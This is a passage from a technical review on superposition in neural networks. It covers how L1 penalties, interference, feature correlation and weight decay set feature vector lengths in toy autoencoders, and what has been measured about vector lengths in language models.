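dw_i/dt = (1 − s_i²)w_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i · w_j) w_j − λ sign(w_i)

The first two terms are the benefit and interference terms of the gradient flow. The third comes from the penalty and moves every non-zero weight towards zero at the same speed.

An L1 penalty on activations acts on a feature's weights only when the feature fires. If one feature fires at a time, firing less often weakens the reconstruction force and the penalty by the same factor. An isolated rare feature then grows more slowly but reaches the same length as a common one, so this penalty has no cut-off frequency, unlike an L2 penalty on the weights. But whether a vector shrinks to zero can depend on its starting length, because the L1 force doesn't weaken as a weight gets smaller.

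### How one weight takes over

Without interference, the absolute value a of a single weight changes at the rate

da/dt = (1 − s_i²)(a − θ), where θ = λ/(1 − s_i²)

Weights above θ grow, and weights below it shrink to zero. The difference between any two non-zero weights grows at a rate proportional to its size.

The total length barely changes in the meantime. It settles where the reconstruction force balances the penalty, which for lengths near 1 gives

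1 − s_i² ≈ λA

where A is the sum of the absolute weights. If the starting weights are Gaussian, A is about 0.8√m once the length is close to 1. The threshold θ is then about 1.25 times the typical size of a weight, and only about 21% of the weights are above it. As the smaller weights disappear, A falls and θ rises, so more weights drop below the threshold. In the end a single weight remains, with a value of about 1 − λ/2.

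One of the group's simulations used m = 100,000, λ = 0.00001 and a starting length of about 0.9. The length first settles at about 0.9987, then slowly approaches 1 while the vector goes from 100,000 non-zero weights to one, so someone measuring only the length would miss almost the whole process.

The balance condition also gives the time course. If k weights are non-zero, A changes at the rate λ(A² − k). While the distribution of weights keeps roughly the same shape, k stays a constant multiple of A², so A falls at a rate proportional to λA². The solution is proportional to 1/(λt), and the number of non-zero weights is therefore of order 1/(λt)². The full prediction in the post has three stages:

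| Training time t | Sum of absolute weights | Number of non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(λ√m) | About √m | About m |
| From 1/(λ√m) to 1/λ | About 1/(λt) | About 1/(λt)² |
| After 1/λ | About 1 | About 1 |

In the simulation, the weights would start to disappear at a time of about 300. About 100 would remain at time 10,000 and one at time 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

### When two features take the same neuron

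At first, interference has little effect on this process. The vectors start in random directions, so they overlap only slightly, and the positive overlaps shrink exponentially. Interference matters later, when two vectors have large weights on the same neuron.

If both weights have the same sign, each feature activates the other's output, and this interference pushes both weights towards zero. For weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the force is 0.096 on the larger and 0.144 on the smaller. The smaller weight therefore usually falls to zero, and its feature ends up on another neuron.

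If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference, and both features can keep the neuron. They then form an opposed pair like the one in the first section, even though other neurons may be free. There are about n²/2 pairs of features. A pair has its largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and these have opposite signs half the time. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about

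n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons when m is 256 and 4 when m is 4,096. The group trained networks over this range, and the results followed the 1/m trend with a constant close to ¼. Reducing the expected number of shared neurons to one would take about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature.

An L1 penalty therefore concentrates each feature on few neurons but doesn't ensure that different features use different ones. In Jermyn and colleagues' networks, a strong L1 penalty harmed performance on the task, and a weak one left more neurons polysemantic.

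The main weakness of the collision result is that no two features ever fire together, so sharing a neuron carries no penalty. One reader of the post predicted that far fewer neurons would be shared if features fired independently, and perhaps none if they fired often enough. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but that the effect was worth measuring.

A short calculation suggests that whether a penalty keeps two features on the same neuron depends on its weight λ and the probability p that each feature is active. Suppose that the two features are active independently, each with the value 1, and that one of their vectors turns by a small angle φ towards an unused neuron. The penalty rises by about pλφ, while the error on inputs with both features falls by about 2p²φ². The shared arrangement is therefore a local minimum, and turning lowers the total loss only once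 φ exceeds about λ/(2p) radians. At p = 0.05, this angle is about 11 degrees if λ is 0.02, but less than a hundredth of a degree if λ is 0.00001. The randomness of training batches could easily turn a vector past the smaller angle, so a weak penalty would probably not keep the two features together.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* names random noise in the neurons as another cause of chance sharing. Noise can favour vectors that lie along the axes even without a penalty. Suppose every neuron receives noise of +σ or −σ, and that without noise the output for an absent feature would be −σ before the ReLU. If that feature's vector has length 1 and lies along one axis, the noise adds at most σ, so the output stays at zero. If the vector has the same length but is spread evenly over many neurons, the noise in the output is nearly Gaussian. The output is then positive about 16% of the time, which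 adds a squared error of about 0.075σ². Turning the vector onto an axis removes this error without changing its length. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every neuron would not have this effect, because it is the same in every direction.

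## Experiments that isolate interference between features

Interference can shorten a vector even without a weight penalty, but in ordinary training this effect is hard to separate from the benefit to the feature's own output. Samanta and colleagues separated the two by changing which outputs counted towards the loss.

### Training only the other outputs

Samanta and colleagues used a network that compresses 16 features into four dimensions and has separate encoder and decoder weights. Each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs, independently of the others, with a value between 0.2 and 1. Two features, A and B, have encoder vectors of length 0.2 that point in opposite directions. For the first 18,000 steps, they trained only the decoder and the biases. They then added a strong penalty on B's squared output and trained for 5,000 more steps with the encoder still fixed. B's output fell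 almost to zero.

They then let the encoder change too, and trained each of 30 such models for another 5,000 steps in three different ways:

| Outputs in the loss | B in the training inputs | Length of B's encoder vector | Error of the other 15 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 0.2000 | 0.0228 |
| The other 15 | As usual | 0.0025 | 0.0152 |
| The other 15 | Always zero | 0.2000 | 0.0162 |
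| Only B's | As usual | 0.1756 | 0.0270 |

When only the other 15 outputs counted toward the loss, B's vector shrank to an eightieth of its length. There was no weight decay, so only the vector's effect on those outputs could have shortened it. If B is always zero, the length stays the same, because the gradient for an encoder vector is proportional to the feature's value.

B's decoder vector gets no gradient when the loss leaves out B's output, so it kept its length instead of growing to compensate for the short encoder vector, and B's gain became very small. Training B's output alone shortened the encoder vector by only 12% on average, probably because an output that is nearly always zero rarely produces a gradient.

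The error of the other outputs fell by 33% when B's vector disappeared, but it also fell by 29% in the models that trained without B and kept its vector. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes to the other encoder vectors rather than from the loss of B's vector.

In a control without the penalty on B's output, that output still worked, and B's vector did not always shrink. The encoder also trained for 5,000 steps, and B's length averaged 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.37. Because lengths can't be negative, a spread this large means that at least one vector grew to about 0.75 or more, while many stayed below the average. Interference was present in these models too, but in some of them the benefit to B's output outweighed it.

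B also became harder to detect when its vector started at 90 or 120 degrees from A's, rather than opposite it, and the encoder could change while B's output was penalized.

### The cost of an independent feature

Samanta and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a short derivation. Let v be B's encoder vector, let ξ be B's value minus its mean, and let σ² be its variance. The list r contains the values of the other features. Suppose that the network's predictions for them are

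r̂ = f₀(r) + C(r) v ξ

where f₀(r) is the prediction when B has its mean value, and the matrix C(r) gives the response of each output to a small shift in the hidden state. Write a(r) = f₀(r) − r for the error that remains when B has its mean value. The squared error is then

‖a + Cvξ‖² = ‖a‖² + 2ξ aᵀCv + ξ² ‖Cv‖²

B is independent of the other features, so ξ averages zero whatever their values are, and the middle term disappears. With n outputs in total, the average loss is

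L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv, where H = E[CᵀC]

The added cost is never negative, and doubling the length of v quadruples it. Under gradient flow, v follows

dv/dt = −(2σ²/n) Hv

Any part of v that changes the other outputs therefore decays exponentially, while any part in a direction that doesn't affect them adds nothing to the loss and stays the same.

The derivation treats f₀ and C as fixed and assumes that C doesn't depend on B. In a network without a ReLU, C contains the decoder weights of the other outputs. With a ReLU, it contains only the weights of the outputs that are on, so the assumption holds only if B doesn't affect which outputs are on.

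The opposed pair shows where this assumption holds. If A has a gain of 1 and a bias of 0, and we ignore the other 14 features, A's output is ReLU(x_A − cx_B), where c is the length of B's vector relative to A's. When A is present, x_A is at least 0.2, and x_B is at most 1, so B can't reduce A's output to zero if c is below 0.2. B then causes an error only when both features are present, which adds 0.0041c² to A's average squared error. Without the ReLU, B would disturb A's output whenever B was present, and the added error would be ten times as large. If c is above 0.2, the quadratic formula is no longer exact, because B can reduce A's output to zero even when A is present.

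The theorem explains why the vector shrinks, but not how fast it shrank in the experiment. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, H would need an eigenvalue of about 186 for the vector to shrink from 0.2 to 0.0025 in 5,000 steps. Samanta and colleagues used Adam, which can change each weight by about 0.001 per step even if the gradient is small, so it can cover this distance in a few hundred steps. The derivation also leaves out the changes in all the other weights.

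*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) penalized interference more heavily by training networks on inputs altered to increase their error. The networks were tied autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and half of the loss came from altered inputs. At all four levels of sparsity, this training shortened more feature vectors to below 0.01 than ordinary training did. When 70 features had small values and 30 had large ones, networks trained with altered inputs dropped exactly the 70 features with small values.

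This result is weaker evidence about interference. Elimadi found that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps, but measured them after training, when the direction of such a short vector may mean little. The size of the alterations could also explain the result. In the sparsest setting, the alterations moved each input a distance of about 0.9, while the weak features never had values above 0.2.

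### What remains when a vector is very short

Samanta and colleagues also tested whether the hidden state still contained information about B by training probes, which are separate models that predict from the hidden state whether B is present. The scores below give the chance that a probe ranks a random input with B above a random input without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The flexible probe consists of many small decision trees. For the last column, the researchers added random noise equal to 10% of the typical size of the hidden state before B's suppression.

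| Outputs in the loss | B in the training inputs | Length | Linear probe | Flexible probe | Flexible probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| The other 15 | As usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| The other 15 | Always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| Only B's | As usual | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

At a length of 0.0025, the linear probe does little better than guessing, but the flexible probe still detects B fairly often. It can do this because the network has no noise of its own. About 21% of inputs contain none of the other 15 features, and for these the hidden state is exactly zero if B is absent and slightly different from zero if B is present. A probe that got these inputs right and guessed on the rest would score 0.68, close to the measured 0.718. Adding a small amount of noise hides the difference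 and lowers the flexible probe's score to 0.506.

A vector near zero length can therefore still carry information, although a network with noisy hidden states may be unable to use it. Length alone doesn't determine how easily a probe can find a feature. In the models that trained without B, B's vector kept its length, but the linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.702 because the vectors around it had changed.

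### Features that occur together

The quadratic penalty depends on B being independent of the other features. If B tends to occur with A, the middle term of the squared error no longer averages to zero. The loss then contains a term proportional to v, which outweighs the quadratic term when the vector is short enough. Because B's presence helps the network predict A, B's vector can grow from zero even if B's own output doesn't count towards the loss.

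For example, suppose that A's output is always 20% too low, and that A and B have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. With all values measured from their means and no ReLU, the error is smallest if B adds a tenth of its value to A's output. If the correlation is zero, the error is smallest if B adds nothing.

Correlation also changes how long A's own vector should be. Suppose that a feature's output never switches off, its bias is free to adjust, and the interference I that it receives is fixed. The gain with the lowest error for that output is

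s² = 1 − Cov(I, x) / Var(x)

A feature's vector can be shorter if interference tends to be higher when the feature is present, because the interference supplies part of the signal, and it has to be longer if interference tends to be lower. If interference is independent of the feature, the best gain is still 1, but the vector's effect on other outputs can still shorten it.

Elhage and colleagues had already found that toy networks treat correlated features differently from independent ones. With enough room, the vectors of two correlated features are at right angles and don't interfere. With less room, they lie side by side, and with too little room for both, the network represents only what the two features have in common.

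In the last case, the two features share one direction, and each vector has length 1/√2, or about 0.71. Each output is then the average of the two values. If the features always fire together with independent values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected total squared error when they fire is 1/12. Storing one feature perfectly and outputting zero for the other gives an expected error of 1/3, which is four times as large. The shorter vectors do better because the other feature contributes half of each output.

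### Short vectors that reconstruct well

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, extend this idea to large groups of features. Suppose that the features are so strongly correlated that m directions capture all their variation. An autoencoder with m dimensions and no ReLU can then reproduce every feature exactly. With all values measured from their means, the interference in output i is

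I_i = (1 − s_i²) x_i

The other features supply exactly the part of the signal that the gain leaves out. The Gram matrix in this solution is a projection onto m dimensions, so the squared lengths sum to m regardless of the number of features. If a network instead filters out interference with a ReLU, every represented feature must have a squared length of about 1, so the squared lengths sum to roughly the number of represented features.

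A network that gives each of m features its own dimension and drops the rest also has a total of m. The correlated solution is better only because it recovers more of the data with the same total.

Prieto and colleagues compared the two strategies on 12 binary features arranged in a circle like the months of the year, where neighbours tend to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network learned roughly the same circular pattern as a linear network. With six to ten dimensions, it instead represented features as pairs pointing in opposite directions.

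The geometry implies very different lengths. In the linear solution with two dimensions, each vector has a squared length of 1/6, or a length of 0.41. If the values rise and fall around the circle like a cosine, the feature at the peak gets a sixth of its output from its own input and five sixths from the other features. In six dimensions, a linear network would have an average squared length of ½, while features in opposed pairs have lengths close to 1. A tight bottleneck therefore favours short vectors whose features contribute to one another's outputs, and extra dimensions can make the vectors longer.

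### Weight decay when features are correlated

Weight decay also favours the solution with the smaller total squared length. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, give the exact result for a network without a ReLU and with an L2 penalty of strength λ on the encoder and decoder weights. The best gain along a main direction of variation with variance σ² is

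1 − λ/σ²

or zero if σ² is below λ. The encoder and decoder weights match at every critical point, so the result also gives the lengths in a tied network.

Features that are too weak to keep a nonzero vector under a penalty on their own can keep one as a group. Suppose that ten features each have variance 1 and always equal one another, so their shared direction has variance 10. With λ = 2, each feature's vector would shrink to zero if the feature were alone. Together, the features keep a gain of 0.8 along the shared direction, and each vector has a length of 0.28 (squared length 0.08). Each output reproduces 80% of its feature's variation, with 8 percentage points from the feature's own vector and 72 from the other nine.

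Prieto and colleagues looked for the same effect in ReLU networks trained on Wikipedia text. The features were 10,000 common words, and each input recorded which of them appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. With 200 dimensions, the vectors of related words formed clear clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

If these networks used the linear solution alone, the root-mean-square length would be 0.14 with 200 dimensions and 0.28 with 800. The cluster maps are good evidence that weight decay changes how features share directions, but they show only the angles between vectors, so they can't be used to check these lengths or measure how much weight decay shortens the vectors.

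Reconstructions of individual words provide more direct evidence that interference can help. When "Christmas" was the only word in an input, its output was 0.2 instead of 1. Its bias was negative, so its gain must have been above 0.2 and its length above 0.45. In real text, related words such as "December" raised the output, and interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Christmas". When "December" appeared without "Christmas", the ReLU and the negative bias helped suppress a false output for "Christmas".

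The reconstruction of "Beatles" depended even more on context. It was close to useless when the word was tested alone, but in real text the network explained more than half of the word's variance. So a feature can have a weak output in isolation and still work well on ordinary inputs.

Some words in these networks did not rely on helpful interference. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the researchers' standard, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. Some of the 522 may not have been helped by their neighbours either, since a word with almost a whole dimension to itself would also pass the linear test.

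### When interference shortens or lengthens a vector

Interference barely changes a vector's length when the ReLU removes most of the resulting error, as it does for pairs of sparse features whose vectors point in opposite directions. Such pairs form more often when the two features rarely occur together. In a separate set of 1,200 training runs, Samanta and colleagues found that the vectors for A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs when the features occurred independently, but in 48% when they never occurred together. Preventing A and B from occurring together also made each slightly rarer, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of co-occurrence.

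Interference shortens a vector when the vector disturbs other outputs and its own output provides too little benefit, as in the ablation, where the network loses most of its ability to reconstruct B. Interference also shortens vectors when correlated features supply part of each other's signal, but the network can still reconstruct those features accurately.

Independent interference lengthens vectors when the network can filter it with a negative bias. For example, Guo and colleagues' noise approximation gives a length of 1.22 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

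The same interference has the opposite effect if the biases are fixed at zero, as in the pentagon. Each absent feature then produces a false output about half the time. If all the vectors must have the same length, the best gain falls to about 0.18, which corresponds to a length of 0.43.

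## What has been measured in language models

In the toy model, the experimenter chooses the features and can read the length of each feature's vector from a weight matrix. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers have used stand-ins, mostly tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads and predicts) or vectors that a sparse autoencoder finds.

### Why length is hard to measure

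Researchers can observe only the product of a feature's value and its vector in a language model's hidden states. Doubling the feature's values and halving the vector's length leaves those hidden states unchanged. The length is therefore defined only after researchers choose a scale for the feature's values.

Most language models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each layer processes it. If every vector in the hidden state became twice as long, the next layer would receive the same input, so only relative lengths matter. *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (2026) describes an extra input vector whose length grew about 40-fold during training. The model normalises this vector before using it, so only its direction has an effect. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) notes that all the input vectors in Google's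 Gemma-4 have the same length by design.

Language models usually write and read features with different weights, so one layer can use longer vectors if the next uses shorter ones, as in the untied toy model.

Sparse autoencoders multiply each learned feature's dictionary vector by an activation, and an L1 penalty keeps most activations at zero. Without a further rule, the autoencoder could cut this penalty by 90% and leave the reconstruction unchanged by making every activation ten times smaller and every dictionary vector ten times longer. Researchers often prevent this by fixing every dictionary vector at length 1, as *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) does. All differences in scale then appear in the activations.

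The penalty also makes the activations too small. Suppose a hidden state contains one dictionary vector with strength a, and the autoencoder gives it the activation z. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, where λ is the penalty's coefficient. It is lowest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. Every nonzero activation is therefore too small by λ/2, which is a larger fraction of the strength of weak features.

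### Output vectors in four model families

Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. They examined the language-model head, the final weight matrix, in open models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The head has one row for each token. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the final hidden state, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

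Every row in these models had a non-zero length, and there were many more rows than dimensions, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the models represent all their tokens in superposition. The average row length hardly changed with model size.

Row lengths in a language-model head follow a different rule from the lengths in the toy model, where a gain of 1 copies a feature exactly. Suppose the final hidden state has length 1 and points along the correct token's row, and all other scores are close to zero. With 50,000 tokens, the row needs a length of about 10.8 to give the correct token a probability of one half, and a longer row would raise the probability further. Liu and colleagues argue that language limits this growth because a sentence usually has several possible continuations. They therefore expect row length to depend on the language and not on the model's width.

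The figure of 10.8 depends on the assumed length of the hidden state. Normalisation typically gives a 1,024-dimensional state a length of about 32 before any learned rescaling. With a state of that length, a row of length 0.34 would be enough. Row lengths from different models are therefore hard to compare directly.

Liu and colleagues also measured the squared cosine between pairs of rows. The average fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width, as in their toy networks, although the data were noisy and they did not fit a line. This is weak evidence that training arranges the rows to reduce interference, because random directions also have an average squared cosine of 1/m. For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, that average is 0.001, and the smallest possible average is 0.00098.

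Treating tokens as features leaves out features that aren't single tokens, such as a text being in French. It also replaces the toy model's task of reconstructing feature values with predicting the next token. In models with separate input and output matrices, the output matrix only reads the hidden state, so its rows don't show how strongly earlier layers write anything into that state.

### What a non-zero length shows

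A token can have a fairly long vector even if the model has never seen it. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured row lengths in four recent open models. Qwen3.8-27B has 243 spare rows in its input matrix that no text can select. Their median length is 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens.

The output matrix of MiniCPM5-2B is a clearer counterexample. The model has 478 reserved tokens that never appeared in training, and their output rows are identical, each with a length of 0.385. For any given hidden state, the model therefore gives all 478 tokens the same score. A test based only on non-zero length would still count each of them as represented.

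Softmax helps explain why such rows have any length. A token whose row is zero has a score of 0, and softmax still gives it some probability. The toy model can turn off an unwanted output with a negative bias, but these heads have no bias, so the row needs some length to push the score below zero. Liu and colleagues made weights grow artificially in some of their toy networks, and they suggest this need for length as one reason language models show strong superposition without such artificial growth.

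Adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. Some of a row's length can therefore come from a shared component that has no effect on predictions.

### Length and token frequency

The toy model doesn't consistently predict whether more common features have longer or shorter vectors. Among represented features, the common ones had slightly shorter vectors in Guo and colleagues' networks but longer ones in Liu and colleagues' networks.

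Three studies compared the lengths of tokens' vectors with the tokens' frequencies. Quemy correlated the lengths of input vectors in 13 models with token counts in a collection of Wikipedia articles. Zhang and colleagues estimated frequencies from 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, plotted length against frequency for OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. The numbers in the table are rank correlations, so a positive value means common tokens tend to have longer vectors.

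| Model | Matrix | Length and frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Shared input and output | −0.46 | Quemy |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Input | −0.29 | Quemy |
| GLM-4.7 | Input | +0.15 | Quemy |
| Pythia, six sizes | Input | +0.38 to +0.51 | Quemy |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Input | +0.39 | Quemy |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Input | +0.68 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Output | +0.03 | Zhang and colleagues |
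| OLMo-1B | Output | Rises, then falls for very common tokens | Lopardo and colleagues |

The direction of the trend depends on the model and the matrix. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier studies in which common tokens had shorter vectors. The two correlations for the input matrix of Qwen3.8-27B differ considerably, probably because Quemy's corpus contains only a quarter of the model's vocabulary.

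A single correlation can also fail to show that lengths rise with frequency and then fall. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median input length rises from 0.78 for the rarest tokens to 1.11 for tokens that appear about once in every 5,600 tokens of text, then falls to 1.05 for the most common. Qwen3.5-9B has the same vocabulary, but its lengths start to fall at a much lower frequency, so the vocabulary alone can't determine where lengths peak.

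The input matrix is a poor test of theories about interference because each position in a text contains exactly one token, so the model never adds two token vectors together at that stage. The positive trends may arise simply because rows start short and lengthen as the model trains on them.

In all 13 of Quemy's models, fewer than 2% of the rows are shorter than half the median length, so the input vectors also don't split into two large groups the way the toy model's vectors do in narrow networks. Some of these short rows belong to unused tokens, but lack of training doesn't explain all of them. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the shortest tenth of the rows had turned as far from their starting directions as the rest.

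### Following vectors through training

Several groups have used public checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Lopardo and colleagues measured how far token vectors turn from their starting directions. After 20,000 steps in a version of OLMo-1B with separate input and output matrices, the average cosine with the starting direction was 0.56 for output rows and 0.87 for input rows, so the output rows had turned much faster. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) used 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B to study how relationships between token vectors form, including the effect of word frequency. Neither study tracked the length of each vector over time.

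He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, came closer by fitting one sparse dictionary to the output rows of 32 checkpoints at once, which they did for three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. Each dictionary feature is a direction that the rows of several tokens share. A token's strength for a feature is the same at every checkpoint, but the feature's vector can change in direction and length. Its length shows when the feature grows or fades.

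He and colleagues did not fix the vectors at length 1. Their penalty depends on strength multiplied by length, so moving scale from one to the other doesn't lower it. The penalty also levels off for large contributions, which avoids most of the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. But each feature's scale is still arbitrary, so only the shape of its growth curve is meaningful, not its height. They also centred and rescaled the rows at each checkpoint, which removes any growth that all rows share.

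In the Pythia models, the dictionary features changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, within about the first 1% of training. Some features in the two smaller models peaked early and then faded, while others lasted or appeared late. Nearly all features in Pythia-6.9B lasted, and most in OLMo-2-7B appeared late. The number of features that seem to peak early and fade depends heavily on whether the first checkpoints are included. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features did so, but only 0.02% did when the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256.

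He and colleagues also trained small models with 31 million parameters, changing only the learning rate of the output matrix. At 0.25, 1 and 4 times the usual rate, the median feature reached its greatest length at steps 128, 64 and 32, respectively. This is expected if the timing depends on the sum of the learning rates up to that point. All three peaks came during the warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising. If it rises linearly, the sum grows with the square of the number of steps, so quadrupling the rate halves the time to reach a given sum.

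Halving the warm-up period left the peak at step 64. By the same calculation, it should have moved to about step 45, but the experiment could not have detected this because it had checkpoints only at steps 32 and 64. Each setting had only one run, so the match is suggestive at best.

### Narrow students of a larger model

Sarkar and Deka tested whether a narrow language model loses features that a wider one has. They used distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. They assumed that a student of width m can hold m/(p ln(1/p)) features, where p is the average firing probability, as in the small-noise estimate for the toy model.

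To estimate p, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 dictionary vectors on Pythia-410M. In layer 12, 28,665 of these vectors were in use, with about 218 active at a time. According to the formula, storing them all takes 1,065 dimensions, slightly more than the teacher's 1,024. They then trained five students with the teacher's depth but different widths. The loss in the table measures how far a student's probabilities are from the teacher's and would be zero for a perfect copy.

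| Student width | Predicted number of lost features | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.586 |

Sarkar and Deka measured a feature's importance by its average squared activation and assumed that students lose the least important features first. They modeled the loss as 0.623 plus 8.97 times the summed importance of the lost features. This explains 99.3% of the variation in loss, but both constants were fitted to only five students. A power law in the width plus a constant fits slightly better.

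The widest student is a problem for the explanation. It has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could in principle copy the teacher exactly, yet its loss is 0.586. Limited capacity can't explain this loss, but incomplete training probably can. The narrower students may also have trained incompletely, to a degree that depends on their width.

The predicted width depends strongly on how many features are active at once. Doubling the number of features the autoencoder found, with the same number active, would raise the required width only from 1,065 to about 1,216. But the number active depends on the L1 penalty, and for layer 8 the paper gives it as about 7,400 in the text and 235 in a table. The higher value would imply a required width of more than 10,000.

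Sarkar and Deka trained linear probes for six broad properties, such as whether a text was French or about sports, but did not check whether any particular dictionary feature had disappeared from a student. At a width of 128, the probes' accuracy on the student differed from their accuracy on the teacher by only 1.3 percentage points on average. They suggest that hundreds of features support each broad property, so many can disappear before a probe fails. That is possible, but the probes then provide no direct evidence that features were lost.

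### Telling real connections from interference

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, examines which connections between features a network uses and which are side effects of overlap. In the tied toy model, the connections are the entries of the Gram matrix. Under one of the note's definitions, a connection counts as real if setting its entry alone to zero raises the loss by more than 0.0001.

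The main example is a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Olah and colleagues trained it twice from different random starts. The real connections were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference in one run was unrelated to that in the other. The plots resemble earlier ones from a one-layer language model, in which a sparse autoencoder had found the features. This resemblance suggests that interference also occurs in language models.

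Olah and colleagues did not apply the loss test to a language model. The test would need a separate measurement for each pair of features, or about 100 trillion measurements for ten million features. They compared signs of a real connection that take less computation to measure, including its size, but only in toy networks. For one feature in the language model, real connections and apparent interference overlapped in size, so a simple size cut-off would misclassify some of them.

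Vector length affects these sizes, although the note doesn't measure its effect separately. Two vectors of length 1.3 with a cosine of 0.3 have an interference entry of 0.51. A feature with a vector of length 0.7 has a gain of only 0.49, so its real connection is smaller than the interference between the two long vectors.

### Which toy-model predictions have been checked

The table covers the main predictions about length and closely related properties. "Compatible" means the measurements agree with the prediction but also have other plausible explanations.

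| Prediction | Status in language models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The average squared cosine between vectors falls as 1/m | Tested for tokens | Roughly true in four model families, but also true of random vectors |
| Length changes with frequency in a consistent direction | Tested for tokens | The direction differs between models and matrices |
| Lengths split into two large groups in narrow networks | Tested only for tokens | Input vectors show no such split |
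| The loss from limited width falls as 1/m | Compatible | Liu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.91, but larger models also have more layers |
| Narrow networks drop the least important features | Compatible | Narrow students have a higher loss, but nobody has identified the dropped features |
| A vector's gain follows an S-shaped curve, more slowly for rare features | Unchecked | – |
| Vectors lengthen to make up for a negative bias | Unchecked | – |
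| Weight decay removes features below a certain frequency | Unchecked | – |
| Within a group, a feature's share of the dimensions is proportional to its squared length | Unchecked | – |

Guo and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to test more of their predictions. Such a test would need to put features on a common scale, for example by dividing each feature's activations by their maximum and multiplying its dictionary vector by the same number. It would also have to correct for the shrinkage caused by any L1 penalty, which would otherwise make the vectors of weak features look shorter than they are.
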